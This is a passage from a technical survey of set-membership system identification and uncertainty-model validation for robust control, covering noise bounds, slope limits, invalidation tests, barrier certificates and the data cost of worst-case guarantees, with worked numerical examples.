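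In this example the interval never misses θ by more than 0.001, so a safety proof with a little slack might still hold. The error can be much larger with several parameters and nearly parallel strips, because a small shift in one strip then moves the corners of the feasible set a long way.

The obvious precaution is to overstate the bound. If the engineer assumes 0.11 when the noise never exceeds 0.1, the interval always contains θ, but its expected half-width rises to 0.012, and no amount of data can bring it below 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that, for linear dynamical systems, the feasible set similarly shrinks to a region whose size is proportional to the overstatement. The exact bound is unknown in most applications, according to *Novel Blind Variants of the OBE Algorithm*, a paper on ellipsoid methods by Nayeri, Lin and Deller.

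The engineer could instead estimate the bound from the data, using the smallest bound that leaves the feasible set non-empty. In the scalar example, this is half the distance between the largest and smallest measurements, which averages 0.098 when the true bound is 0.1. The estimate never exceeds the true bound, and using it shrinks the interval to a single point that almost certainly isn't θ. Li and colleagues add a margin to the estimate, calculated from their theorem on how fast the set shrinks. The resulting set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, provided that the noise values are independent draws from one distribution. This replaces the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one and brings back the kind of statistical assumption that bounded noise was meant to avoid.

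Norton points out that a single measurement outside the assumed bound can corrupt the result, but that if a new measurement's strip does not overlap the current set, at least one assumption must be wrong.

### From parameters to functions

A feasible set of parameters is useful only if the model has the right form. Each measurement confines the parameters to a flat strip only if the model is linear in them. Suppose y = θ² + w, the noise w is at most 0.1 in magnitude, and the measurement is 1. Then θ lies either between 0.95 and 1.05 or between −1.05 and −0.95, so the feasible set is two separate intervals. Bravo and colleagues (2008) state that the exact set for such models can be non-convex and disconnected, and that computing it is NP-hard. Their algorithm starts with a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and repeatedly cuts off pieces that are provably inconsistent with the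 data.

Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, avoid parameters altogether. Their model is

yₖ = f(xₖ) + dₖ,

where xₖ lists recent outputs and inputs, yₖ is the next output and dₖ is an error of at most ε. They don't assume that f is linear, polynomial or a neural network. They assume only that its gradient never exceeds a constant γ in size, so the output can't change faster than γ per unit of distance between inputs. (This γ limits a slope. It is not the bound on model error from the first section.) The feasible systems set contains every differentiable function that satisfies the slope limit and passes within ε of every measurement.

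This set has infinitely many dimensions, yet its upper and lower limits at any point are easy to compute. At a measured point xₖ, the function is at most yₖ + ε. As we move away from xₖ, it can climb at a rate of at most γ, so it stays below a cone that opens upwards from the point (xₖ, yₖ + ε). It has to stay below the cones of all the measurements, and therefore below the lowest of them. The same argument with cones that open downwards gives the lower limit:

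upper(x) = minₖ (yₖ + ε + γ‖x − xₖ‖)
lower(x) = maxₖ (yₖ − ε − γ‖x − xₖ‖).

Our example has three measurements with a single input, (0, 0), (1, 0.6) and (2, 0.9), and a noise bound of 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the upper cones at 1.5 have heights of 0.85, 0.95 and 1.25, and the lower cones have heights of −0.85, 0.25 and 0.55. So f(1.5) lies between 0.55, the highest lower cone, and 0.85, the lowest upper cone. The upper bound comes from the measurement at 0, although it is the farthest away. With γ = 1, the same calculation gives 0.3 to 1.2, an interval three times as wide.

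Milanese and Novara prove that these limits are optimal, meaning no method could derive tighter ones from the same data and assumptions. The upper limit is a function that changes no faster than γ and passes within ε of every measurement. It is outside the feasible set only because it has corners, where its gradient doesn't exist. Rounding off the corners gives members of the set that come as close to the upper limit as we like, so any tighter upper limit on f would exclude a function that could have produced the data.

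The best single estimate is the average of the two limits, which Milanese and Novara call the central estimate. Its largest possible error is half the distance between the limits, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error, whether error is measured as the maximum over the region or some average over it. The idea was used earlier for parameters, where the central estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set, according to Taragna's course slides, *Set Membership Identification Theory*.

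The estimate with the smallest worst-case error may not look like a plausible system. In the three-point example with γ = 1, the central estimate is a staircase. It is flat at 0.6 around the second measurement, climbs at a slope of 1 between 1.35 and 1.65, and is flat again at 0.9. Near each measurement, the output appears not to respond to the input, so an engineer who needs the slope of f to design a controller can't read it off this curve.

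### Which constants do the data allow?

If γ or ε is too small, no function satisfies all the conditions, and the feasible systems set is empty. To check, Milanese and Novara compare the upper limit at each measured point with the lowest value that the measurement there permits, yₖ − ε. If the upper limit is higher at every measured point, the set is certainly non-empty, and if it is lower at any of them, the set is empty. Only exact equality leaves the question open. Written out for pairs of measurements, the condition for a non-empty set is

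|yⱼ − yₖ| ≤ 2ε + γ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖.

In the example, the first two measurements differ by 0.6, of which noise can explain 0.2, so γ must be at least 0.4. The last two require only that γ be at least 0.1, and the first and third that it be at least 0.35. The smallest γ that fits the data is therefore 0.4, and every larger value fits too. The data give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 1, or 1 to 0.5, although the interval at 1.5 is three times as wide when γ is 1 as when it is 0.5.

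The noise bound is also uncertain, so Milanese and Novara plot the smallest allowed γ for each choice of noise bound. Their bound has a fixed part and a part proportional to the output, so the plot is a surface over two quantities. Values of γ below the surface are falsified, because no function with such a γ fits the data within the noise bound. Milanese and Novara call values above it validated but acknowledge that future measurements may still contradict them, so "unfalsified" is more exact.

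With only a fixed noise bound ε, the surface reduces to a curve that gives the smallest γ for each ε. For the three measurements, this γ falls from 0.6 at ε = 0 to 0.3 at ε = 0.15, and reaches zero at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.45, noise can explain all the variation in the data, so the constant function f = 0.45 fits every measurement and the predicted value at 1.5 is exactly 0.45. That value is outside the interval of 0.55 to 0.85 given by ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Both pairs of constants are unfalsified, but their guaranteed intervals don't overlap, so at least one of the guarantees is false. Choosing between ε and γ raises the same difficulty that Smith and Doyle had in dividing the leftover error between noise and unknown dynamics.

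Milanese and Novara recommend a procedure for choosing γ and the noise bound. The engineer first fits a rough model, for example a small neural network, and sets γ to about its steepest slope. The fixed part of the noise bound comes from the sensor's accuracy. For the proportional part, the engineer tries unfalsified values and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error on held-out data. The engineer also uses the rough model to estimate how strongly the output depends on each input, then rescales the inputs so that one γ suits them all.

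This is a sensible way to get accurate predictions, but it doesn't make γ a bound. The steepest slope of a fitted network only estimates the real system's, and the estimate can be too low where data are scarce or the network smooths over a sharp change.

A single γ for the whole region can also make the bounds looser than necessary, since a system that is steep in one place may be gentle everywhere else. Milanese and Novara therefore fit any model g first, then apply the method to the residual f − g with its own slope limit, γ_Δ. The limits on f are then g plus the limits on the residual. If g is good, the residual varies slowly, and the cones are nearly flat. Novara notes in later course slides, *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, that this adds uncertainty bounds to a model produced by any other method, including a neural network.

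### Three test cases

Milanese and Novara tested the method on measurements from a water heater and on simulated data from two mechanical systems. In each case they simulated the fitted models on data that they hadn't used for fitting. The table gives the root mean square errors they reported, each row in its own units.

| System | Set membership, one γ | Set membership on a residual | Neural networks | Other methods |
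|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 (just-in-time), 1.02 (fuzzy) |
| Vehicle suspension | not reported | 0.65 | 0.66 | none |
| Mass, spring and damper | not reported | 0.091 | 0.299 and 0.262 | none |

The heater is a volume of water with an electric heating element. The data are 3,000 samples of its temperature and control voltage, taken every 3 seconds, and Milanese and Novara tested on the last 1,000. The best neural network had eight neurons, and its steepest slope, after rescaling, was 2.5, so they set γ to 2.7. They set the fixed part of the noise bound to 0.5 °C, the accuracy of the temperature sensor, and the proportional part to 3%. With these constants, the method did better than a fuzzy-logic model but worse than the network and a just-in-time model, which fits a small local model to similar past data for each prediction. The just-in-time and fuzzy-logic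 results came from an earlier paper on the same data. When Milanese and Novara applied the method to the network's residual, the error was the lowest of all, about 12% below that of the network alone.

The suspension data came from a simulated half-car, a model with one front and one rear wheel, driving at 60 km/h over a random road. Electric currents control how strongly the suspension damps. The models predicted the vertical acceleration of the front of the chassis from 16 quantities, including the last eight accelerations, the road height under both wheels and the two currents. The measured accelerations had errors of up to 5%. Milanese and Novara fitted the models to the first 20 seconds and tested them on the last 4. The correction to a six-neuron network reduced the error only from 0.66 to 0.65. They read a negligible correction as a sign that the network was flexible enough and its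 training had found a good solution. But a correction can also be small because the chosen noise bound is large enough to hide a real error, and in this test the bound on the residual's noise included a proportional part of 70%.

The simulated mass, spring and damper has an input that saturates, so pushing harder eventually has little further effect. Its equation is

y⁺ = 1.8y − 0.82y⁻ + 0.0024 sin(y⁻) + 0.047 tanh(3u),

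where y is the position, y⁻ the previous position, y⁺ the next one and u the force, between −1 and 1. Milanese and Novara fitted a linear model to 5,000 noisy samples, with coefficients of 1.8, −0.81 and 0.06, and applied the set-membership method to its residual. They compared the result with two neural networks, one trained to predict a single step ahead from measured positions, and one trained on its own earlier predictions. Training of the second kind tended to get stuck in poor solutions, and its best result came from starting with the parameters of the first. On one-step predictions, the set-membership model's error was 0.005, against 0.008 and 0.009 for the networks. In simulation, where errors build up over many steps, its error was about a third of that of the better network. Since the comparison doesn't include the linear model alone, it's unclear how much of the advantage came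 from the set-membership correction.

All three comparisons concern the point estimate. They don't test whether the upper and lower limits contain the true function, which a safety proof would rely on. We can check the assumption behind the limits for the last system because its equation is known. Milanese and Novara set the slope limit of the residual, γ_Δ, to 0.0024. When the force is near zero, the true output changes by 0.047 × 3 = 0.141 per unit of force, and the linear model's output by 0.06. The residual's slope is therefore at least 0.081, more than 30 times the assumed limit.

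The true system is therefore not in the feasible set, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the limits contain it. The test for an empty set could easily miss this, because the part of the residual that depends on the force, though steep, never exceeds 0.016. The noise bound was 0.08, so noise could account for all of it. The method still gave the most accurate predictions of the three models.

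## Can data confirm an uncertainty model?

Because Milanese and Novara's noise bound was loose, the data did not reveal that their slope limit was far too small. The same can happen with a robust-control model, which has allowances for noise and for the perturbation Δ. If one allowance is too small, slack in the other can make up the difference, so the model can still fit the data.

In 1989, Smith and Doyle asked whether such a model could have produced a given record, and in 1992 they worked out how to answer this. They look for a noise signal and a Δ, both within the model's bounds, with which the model reproduces the record exactly. They call such a pair admissible. If no admissible pair exists, the record contradicts the model.

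We can fairly require the model to reproduce the record exactly because its noise term includes the sensor's errors. Asking whether the model could have produced the record requires no assumption about the physical system, which may be nonlinear or may drift. An admissible pair is only one way the model could have done so, and Smith and Doyle do not claim that either member of the pair corresponds to anything in the physical system.

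### Three measurements, three explanations

Take a motor whose force should equal the command it receives. The uncertainty model is

y = (1 + Δ)u + n,

where u is the command, y the measured force and n the noise. Write D for the bound on the size of Δ and N for the bound on the size of n. The engineer commands 1, 2 and 4 and measures 1.3, 2.2 and 4.8, so the nominal model is off by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8.

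Suppose first that Δ may change between measurements. At command u it can account for an error of up to Du, and noise can account for another N. An admissible pair then exists if

0.3 ≤ D + N, 0.2 ≤ 2D + N and 0.8 ≤ 4D + N.

Many choices of D and N satisfy all three conditions. The table lists three. In each, reducing any non-zero bound would make the record contradict the model.

| Bound on Δ | Bound on noise | Source of the errors | Error allowed at u = 10 |
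|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | noise only | 0.8 |
| 0.167 | 0.133 | both | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Δ only | 3.0 |

The table quantifies the ambiguity between noise and Δ that Smith and Doyle describe. The choices that are only just consistent with the data form a curve, much like the validation surface of Milanese and Novara, and the error allowed at a command of 10 varies almost fourfold along it. The choice matters even more under feedback, because a controller designed for the first row has no protection against the kind of error that made the long pendulum fall.

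Now suppose that the engineer also claims that Δ is constant. Without noise, the three measurements require a Δ of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the record invalidates the last row. A larger bound on Δ wouldn't help, because no constant fits unless the noise bound is at least 0.133. The record doesn't invalidate the middle row, but only Δ = 1/6 fits, and the noise has to be at its limit in all three measurements, first positive, then negative, then positive.

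The stricter claim also makes the data more useful. If the engineer trusts the noise bound of 0.133, the record determines that Δ is 1/6, just as strips determine parameters in set-membership identification. The predicted force at a command of 10 is then 11.67 ± 0.133, whereas the model with a varying Δ allows any force within 1.8 of 10.

### Finding the smallest noise that fits

For dynamic systems, Smith and Doyle look for the smallest noise that, together with some Δ within its bound, explains the data. If that noise exceeds the noise bound, the data contradict the model.

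Under the multiplicative model P̃ = (1 + WΔ)P, if the input and output at a single frequency are U and Y, the nominal model's error is |Y − PU|. Δ can account for at most |WPU| of this error, and noise must account for the rest. Take the plant 1/(s + 1) with its two neglected lags of 0.1 s, and suppose an engineer claims a flat weight of W = 0.5. For an input sine wave of amplitude 1 at 5 rad/s, the nominal model predicts an output of amplitude 0.196. The lags cause an error of 0.162, of which Δ covers at most 0.098, so noise must account for at least 0.064. If the noise at this frequency can't exceed 0.02, the experiment invalidates the weight. At 1 rad/s the model is off by only 20%, which the same weight covers without any noise.

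Smith and Doyle limit the energy of the noise over the whole experiment, so they add up the smallest noise energies at all frequencies and compare the total with the limit. If there are several unknown blocks, or if Δ sits inside a loop, subtraction is not enough because the signals that enter Δ are unknown. The minimisation is then related to the structured singular value μ. It is convex for simple structures with at most two blocks. For other structures, Smith and Doyle describe how to compute a lower limit on the required noise, which is enough to invalidate a model.

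A total above the noise limit rules the model out, but a total below it doesn't prove that an admissible pair exists. The method finds Δ separately at each frequency, and a system with those values might have to respond to an input before it arrives, which no physical system can do.

Even an exact test would not settle what the next experiment will show, so Smith and Doyle write that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". They used "invalidation" in the title of their 1989 paper and "validation" in the title of their 1992 paper, though they call the latter term misleading in the text. They allow that a model's success in accounting for every experiment so far gives some confidence, but little hard information about whether the model applies.

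### Culling models and detecting faults

Invalidation is useful even though it can't confirm a model. An engineer with several candidate models can discard those that the data contradict, and later researchers used similar reasoning to discard controllers. Engineers also simplify models with many unknown parts by replacing several blocks of Δ with a single block meant to cover them all. Testing the simplified model against data from the machine can show that it no longer covers the machine's behavior.

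Smith and Doyle also propose the test as a fault detector. While the machine runs, a computer keeps calculating the smallest Δ and noise that account for the latest data. Slow growth in these may mean that the machine is wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean that something has broken. Suppose that the motor stayed within the bounds in the middle row of the table until a command of 2 produced a force of 1.2. With noise of at most 0.133, this requires a Δ of −0.33, twice the bound. Such an alarm means that the model no longer describes the motor, but the engineer has to find out separately whether the motor has changed or the model was wrong from the start.

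In his doctoral thesis, *Model Validation for Uncertain Systems*, Smith (1990) applied the theory to a laboratory process-control experiment. He followed the typical steps for building a robust-control model of a physical system, and used the smallest-noise calculation to show by example how uncertain models can fail to describe such a system adequately. Smith (1995) covers the application in a later article, *Model validation for robust control*. The theory limited his choice of experiment because it assumes that noise has limited energy and that the engineer has measurements by frequency. Smith and Doyle call these assumptions very restrictive for the design of experiments.

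### Testing a record sample by sample

Engineers usually record signals over time. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) test an uncertainty model directly on such a record by solving a convex problem or a linear program.

Their method depends on knowing when some Δ could have turned one signal into another. Let z be the signal that enters Δ and v the signal that comes out. If Δ starts at rest, can't respond before its input arrives and can't amplify energy by more than a factor of γ², then at every sample i the energy that has come out obeys

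v₁² + … + vᵢ² ≤ γ²(z₁² + … + zᵢ²).

According to Smith and Dullerud's *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* (2002), Poolla and colleagues proved the converse for a linear Δ that may vary with time. If the inequality holds at every sample, some such Δ within the bound maps z to v.

In the motor example, z is the command u, and v is the output minus the nominal model's prediction and the noise, y − u − n. Only n is unknown. Each inequality restricts n to a convex region, as does the noise bound, and a computer can reliably check whether convex regions overlap. Without noise, γ must be at least 0.3 to fit the first sample, and a smaller γ would fit the later ones.

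The answer changes if Δ has memory but is time-invariant, meaning that it responds to the same command in the same way whenever the command comes. Without noise, the motor's record determines the first three values of Δ's response to a brief unit command, which are 0.3 at once, −0.4 one sample later and 0.4 after two. For example, the error in the second measurement is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. A theorem of Carathéodory gives the smallest γ for which a time-invariant system can have these three response values. It is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns the three commands into the three errors, about 0.82.

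| Claim about Δ, with no noise | Smallest bound that fits the record |
|---|---|
| Linear, may vary with time | 0.30 |
| Linear, with memory, doesn't vary with time | 0.82 |
| A constant factor | none fits |

An engineer who believes Δ is time-invariant and claims a bound of 0.5 is therefore wrong, but the test for a time-varying Δ would not reveal the error.

Some engineers have both time-domain and frequency-domain data. *LFT uncertain model validation with time- and frequency-domain measurements* (1999) shows that validating an uncertainty model against both splits into two independent convex tests, one for each kind of data.

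### Several unknown blocks

These calculations are easy because the engineer knows what enters Δ. When several unknown parts feed one another, both z and v depend on unknown signals, and the constraint |v| ≤ |z| is no longer convex. The pairs (z, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (0, 1), doesn't. An algorithm that searches for an explanation can therefore get stuck, and its failure to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

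Toker and Chen (1996), in *Time domain validation of structured uncertainty model sets*, showed that validation is NP-hard when Δ has several blocks, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself. They also rewrote the problem in terms of μ for real-valued unknowns, which let engineers apply existing upper and lower bounds on μ. For simplified versions of the problem, they proposed randomised algorithms.

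Another option is to enlarge the model set until the test becomes tractable. *Model validation for nonlinear feedback systems* (2000) allows each block of Δ to vary with time and obtains a convex test with only one variable per block. With a single block, the test is exact. With more blocks, it can prove that the data contradict the model, but it may miss a contradiction.

Such tests look for a weighted sum that rules out every explanation at once. Each candidate explanation has a noise margin, which is how far the noise is below its bound, and a margin for each block, which is how far the block's output is below what its input permits. In an admissible explanation, the noise margin is positive and no block margin is negative. The computer searches for non-negative weights on the block margins such that the noise margin plus their weighted sum can't be positive for any signals that fit the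 record. If it finds them, no admissible explanation exists. Smith and Dullerud use the same argument for more general constraints, such as a requirement that the noise look random, with little correlation between its values at different times.

A constant Δ is a special case of a time-varying Δ, so if a record contradicts the model even when Δ may vary, the engineer can also reject the model with a constant Δ. But a record that is consistent with a time-varying Δ may still contradict the model with a constant Δ, as the noise-free motor showed.

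Real machines often lie between the two, since a motor's strength drifts with temperature but rarely jumps. In the motor example, limiting how much Δ can change between measurements adds only a few linear inequalities, so the test remains easy. Without noise, Δ must change by 0.2 and then by 0.1 to fit the record. The last row of the first table passes the test if Δ may change by 0.2 between measurements, but fails if the limit is 0.1.

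### Contradicting a nonlinear model

The linear tests require writing down all signals that fit a record. This is rarely possible for a nonlinear model, and simulation can't replace it because there are infinitely many starting states and parameter values to try.

*Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (Prajna, 2003) describes a way to test a model without computing its trajectories. Suppose measurements show roughly where the state was at the start and at some later time. The method looks for a function B of the state, the parameters and time that never increases along any trajectory of the model, but is larger everywhere in the later region than anywhere in the starting region. If such a function exists, no trajectory of the model leads from the starting region to the later one, whatever the parameters.

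Take a body that slows down according to x′ = −px − x³, where x is its speed and the engineer believes that the friction coefficient p is at least 0.5. Measurements put the speed between 0.9 and 1.1 at the start and between 0.5 and 0.6 two seconds later. Let B = x²eᵗ. Along any trajectory,

B′ = eᵗ[(1 − 2p)x² − 2x⁴],

which is never positive when p is at least 0.5. At the start, B is at most 1.1² = 1.21. Two seconds later it would have to be at least 0.5² × e² = 1.85. No trajectory fits, so either the equation or the limit on p is wrong, and the proof required neither a solution of the equation nor a trial value of p.

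Finding B is the hard part. Prajna searches for it by convex optimisation, using the fact that a polynomial can't be negative if it is a sum of squares. The method also covers models with uncertain dynamics and models that switch between modes. If the search fails, the model may still be wrong, because a more complicated B might exist. Each recorded trajectory adds constraints to the search, and *A sublinear algorithm for barrier-certificate-based data-driven model validation of dynamical systems* addresses the computation needed to use many of them.

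In *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Rantzer describe the same method as a proof of safety, in which B shows that no trajectory leads from the initial states to an unsafe region. In validation, the region where the engineer measured the later state replaces the unsafe region, so the same kind of proof can show that the model is wrong.

### Models that nothing could contradict

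A model that passes these tests is called unfalsified. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, trace the word to the philosopher Karl Popper, who required that a scientific hypothesis be open to refutation. Smith and Dullerud prefer to say that the data corroborate the model. Passing is informative only if the model could have failed, because an unfalsifiable model, which no obtainable data could contradict, also passes.

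A loose noise bound is the easiest way to make a model pass. Suppose the motor accepts commands between −4 and 4, and the sensor's scale runs from −5 to 5. The reading can then never differ from the nominal force by more than 9, so with a noise bound of 9, the model passes every experiment that anyone could run on this motor, even with Δ fixed at zero. Smaller bounds can hide smaller errors. For example, a noise bound of 0.8 with Δ fixed at zero can hide a gain error of up to 20%, as long as commands stay between −4 and 4.

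A perturbation that varies freely also weakens the test, because the measurements no longer constrain one another. If the engineer commands 2 twice and measures 2.2 and then 2.6, no constant gain fits both readings without noise, whereas a varying gain fits any pair of readings within its bound. The bound can still be tested, since an error above 30% contradicts a bound of 0.3. But if the engineer raises the bound after each violation, no result can refute the model, and it places no limit on the next measurement.

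Hühnerbein and colleagues' optimistic method computes the smallest uncertainty that could explain a data record. They prove that this value never falls as the record grows, so it permanently rules out every smaller bound. It is a lower limit on the uncertainty and gives no upper limit. For the motor with Δ fixed at zero, the smallest noise bound is 0.3 after the first and second measurements and 0.8 after the third.

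Their pessimistic method instead covers every disturbance consistent with the record. It works only if the record and the model's other assumptions limit the disturbances. If Δ is unbounded, noise of any size fits the motor's record because a suitable Δ cancels it, so no pessimistic bound exists. Hühnerbein and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated pendulum on a cart, using a linear model whose uncertainty had to cover the linearisation error. The pessimistic bound was always above the optimistic one, but it rose and fell as data arrived. A value computed from the first part of a record may therefore be too small for the rest, which limits its use as a guarantee.

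Some bounds are untestable because nobody can run the experiment. The middle row of the first table limits the error at a command of 10 to 1.8. A single measurement there could contradict that bound, but nobody can take it if the motor would burn out above 4. The bound may be true, but its only support is the assumption that Δ behaves at 10 as it does at 4. Bounds on a drone's model error have the same problem in states that the drone would reach only in a crash.

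### What makes a test severe

No experiment can prove a bound, but passing a test is evidence for the bound if a false one would almost certainly have failed. Such a test is severe, and in simple cases we can calculate how severe.

Suppose the engineer claims D = 0.167 and N = 0.133 and trusts the noise bound. Let the true gain error be δ, larger than D. Noise can hide the excess as long as (δ − D)u is at most 2N, because in the worst case the true noise is at its negative limit while the model allows for noise at its positive limit. At a command of 4, any gain error above 23% is certain to show. An error of 20% might not, and the engineer has to command more than 8 to be certain of exposing it. The motor's three measurements were therefore a severe test for an error of 30% but a weak one for an error of 20%.

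The calculation relies on the noise bound. *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control* (Oomen and Bosgra, 2008) addresses how to find a trustworthy one. It defines a disturbance as a signal independent of the input. Standard validation tests instead allow the noise to follow the input exactly, so it can look like a model error. Oomen and Bosgra consider the results overly optimistic because the tests then attribute too little to Δ.

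To separate noise from the system's response, Oomen and Bosgra apply the same periodic input many times. The part of the output that repeats is the system's response, and the variation between repetitions shows the size of the noise. Suppose that the engineer commands 4 ten times and every reading is between 4.7 and 4.9. The error is about 0.8 each time and varies by only 0.1 either way, so noise is no longer a credible explanation for it. Strictly, the readings still don't contradict a noise bound of 0.8, because the noise could have been close to 0.8 ten times in a row. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the noise. Oomen and Bosgra make a mild statistical one, which lets them convert the variation into a noise bound that holds with a chosen probability.

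They also use larger inputs. Increasing the input increases any error it causes by the same factor but leaves the noise unchanged, so noise can account for a smaller share of the model's error. Commanding 8 instead of 4, for example, halves that share. Oomen and Bosgra illustrate the method on a simulated example and represent the true system as linear and time-invariant. A real motor may saturate at high commands, in which case the larger input reveals a different error from the one that matters at low commands.

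The frequency of the test input matters as much as its size. The flat weight of 0.5 for the plant with two lags passes any number of tests at 1 rad/s, but one test at 5 rad/s is enough to reject it if the noise is small. Slow tests give good evidence only about slow motions, and a fast controller depends on the model at frequencies that those tests never reached.

Finally, a test is severe only if the engineer fixes the bound before seeing the data. A bound set to the largest error in a record can't fail on that record, however large and varied the inputs were. A new experiment can contradict it, and the engineer learns most from the inputs most likely to expose a false bound. These often include large commands and fast motions, which are also the most likely to damage the machine.

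## What does a worst-case guarantee cost in data and in precision?

A test of a bound is severe if its inputs would reveal that the bound is false. For a linear system with memory, we can count how many such inputs a worst-case guarantee requires, and the number can be very large.

Take a machine whose output depends on its last N inputs:

yᵢ = h₁uᵢ₋₁ + h₂uᵢ₋₂ + … + h_N uᵢ₋N + dᵢ.

The coefficients h₁ to h_N are the impulse response, which is what the output does after a single input of size 1. The noise d never exceeds ε, and the engineer may choose any inputs between −1 and 1. The distance between two impulse responses is the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients, which is the largest amount by which the two models' outputs can differ for any permitted input.

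The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between two of its members. An estimate taken from the set is wrong by at most the diameter, and no method can guarantee an error below half of it. The worst-case diameter can't fall below 2ε, however long the experiment runs. This is because two responses 2ε apart produce outputs that differ by at most 2ε, and noise of up to ε in opposite directions can make those outputs look identical.

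*The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems* (Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis, 1993) proves that reaching a diameter of 2ε takes at least 2^(N−1) + N − 1 samples, and that 2^N + N − 1 are enough. According to the paper, values of N around 20 or 30 are common in practice. At 100 samples per second, the lower bound is almost an hour and a half of data (524,307 samples) for N = 20 and 62 days for N = 30.

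### Two opposite systems that both give zero

Suppose N is 3, the noise bound is 0.1, and the engineer applies a constant push of 1. If the true response is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05), the output never exceeds 0.05, so noise can cancel it and make the sensor read zero throughout. The response (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) also gives a reading of zero if the noise has the opposite sign. Both systems fit the record, although they are 0.3 apart.

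To tell them apart, the engineer has to push 1, −1, 1. All three terms then have the same sign, and the outputs are 0.15 and −0.15. Noise of 0.1 can't make the two readings equal.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the experiment never contains some pattern of N signs in a row, nor its opposite. Consider the response whose N coefficients have those signs in reverse time order and all have size ε/(N − 1). At every sample, the N terms in the output have mixed signs, so the output stays within ε and noise can cancel it. The same is true of the opposite response, and the two are 2Nε/(N − 1) apart, which is more than 2ε.

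An experiment that reaches the smallest diameter must therefore contain every sign pattern or its opposite. There are 2^(N−1) such pairs, and after the first N − 1 samples, each new sample completes one more pattern. For N = 3, the minimum is six samples, which the input 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 achieves.

### Settling for a larger error

An engineer might accept a diameter K times as large as the smallest possible one. Dahleh and colleagues prove that the number of samples still grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(cN), where

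c = 1 − H(½ − 1/(2K)) and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For K = 2, c is 0.19, so the requirement doubles with every five or so extra coefficients instead of with every one.

The proof gives each coefficient a size of Kε/N and a sign chosen by a coin toss. If K = 2 and every input is 1 or −1, the output at a given moment can reach ε only if at least three quarters of the signs match the recent inputs, or at least three quarters oppose them. The probability of a match that large equals the probability of at least three quarters heads in N tosses, which is about 2% for N = 20 and about 3 in 10 million for N = 100. Each sample adds only one more chance for the output to reach ε, so a short experiment always leaves some choice of signs for which noise can hide both the system and its opposite.

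The table shows the theorem's lower bounds on the number of samples.

| Coefficients N | Smallest diameter, 2ε | 25% larger | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 524,307 | 798 | 6 |
| 40 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 million | 93 |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 240,000 |

Dahleh and colleagues say this theorem is as disappointing as the one for the smallest diameter. That is fair for long responses, but for N = 20 the lower bound is only six samples, which rules out almost no experiment lengths, and tolerating twice the smallest diameter may make the experiment short enough to be practical. The theorem can't show whether it does, because it establishes the exact growth rate only as N becomes large.

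### When noise can't follow the input

In these proofs, the noise cancels the system's response at every sample, which a draught or an electronic sensor has no mechanism for doing. If we assume that the noise is random and independent of the input, we need much less data to reach a given precision.

Suppose N is 20 and the noise values are independent draws, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The engineer applies one push of size 1 and records the next 20 samples, each of which shows one coefficient plus noise. After 100 repetitions, or 2,000 samples, the average for each coefficient has a standard error of 0.0058, and the 20 absolute errors typically add up to about 0.09. Against worst-case noise, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.1, even with unlimited samples. Repetition doesn't help because the noise could take the same value after every push.

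The noise may not have to be fully random to avoid an exponential data requirement. Tikku and Ljung (1995), in *Worst-case identification in l1 for f.i.r linear systems*, derive how much data is needed under several noise models, and conclude that the amount can be quite reasonable if the way the noise spreads its energy meets mild constraints. This suggests that a few very unusual noise signals cause the exponential requirement.

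Tu, Boczar and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification*, derive how many samples are needed under Gaussian noise when the response is estimated by least squares from sine and cosine inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to the response length N and to the inverse square of the allowed error, measured in the H∞ norm. They also prove that, when the response really has length N, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The sum of absolute differences, which Dahleh and colleagues use, is at most √N times the H∞ norm, so the number of samples needed under their measure is still polynomial in N.

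Tu and colleagues' guarantee requires less data, but it holds only with a chosen probability. It also fails if the noise depends on the input. For example, if pushing the system shakes the sensor's mounting, the same error recurs in every repetition and averaging doesn't remove it.

With little data, the probabilistic guarantee can also be uninformative. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) points out that replacing a known noise distribution with a bounded set can make the conditions for a controller overly conservative. But its bound on the probability of failure can exceed 1 when there are too few samples. For a fixed amount of data, demanding a more accurate estimate lowers the confidence the engineer can claim.

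### Feasible sets under random noise

The worst-case diameter covers every noise signal that could occur. The engineer has only one record, however, and can compute the feasible set for that record, which may be far smaller. For the sensor that measured a constant 100 times, the worst-case interval is 0.2 wide, but the expected width with uniform noise is 0.004.

Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, calculate how fast feasible sets shrink for models of the form

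x⁺ = Θφ(x, u) + w.

Here φ is a list of known functions and Θ is a matrix of unknown numbers. A pendulum fits this form, with the sine of the angle as one of the functions. With T samples, the diameter of the feasible set shrinks as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, while the least-squares error shrinks as 1/√T. According to Musavi and colleagues, the same comparison holds for linear systems.

If the noise bound holds, the feasible set always contains the true parameters, whatever values the noise takes within the bound. In this result, only the claim that the set is small depends on probability, and the engineer can check it by computing the set.

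The rate requires several assumptions about the system and the noise:

- The noise values are bounded, independent draws from one distribution, and so are the random inputs (possibly added to a controller's output).
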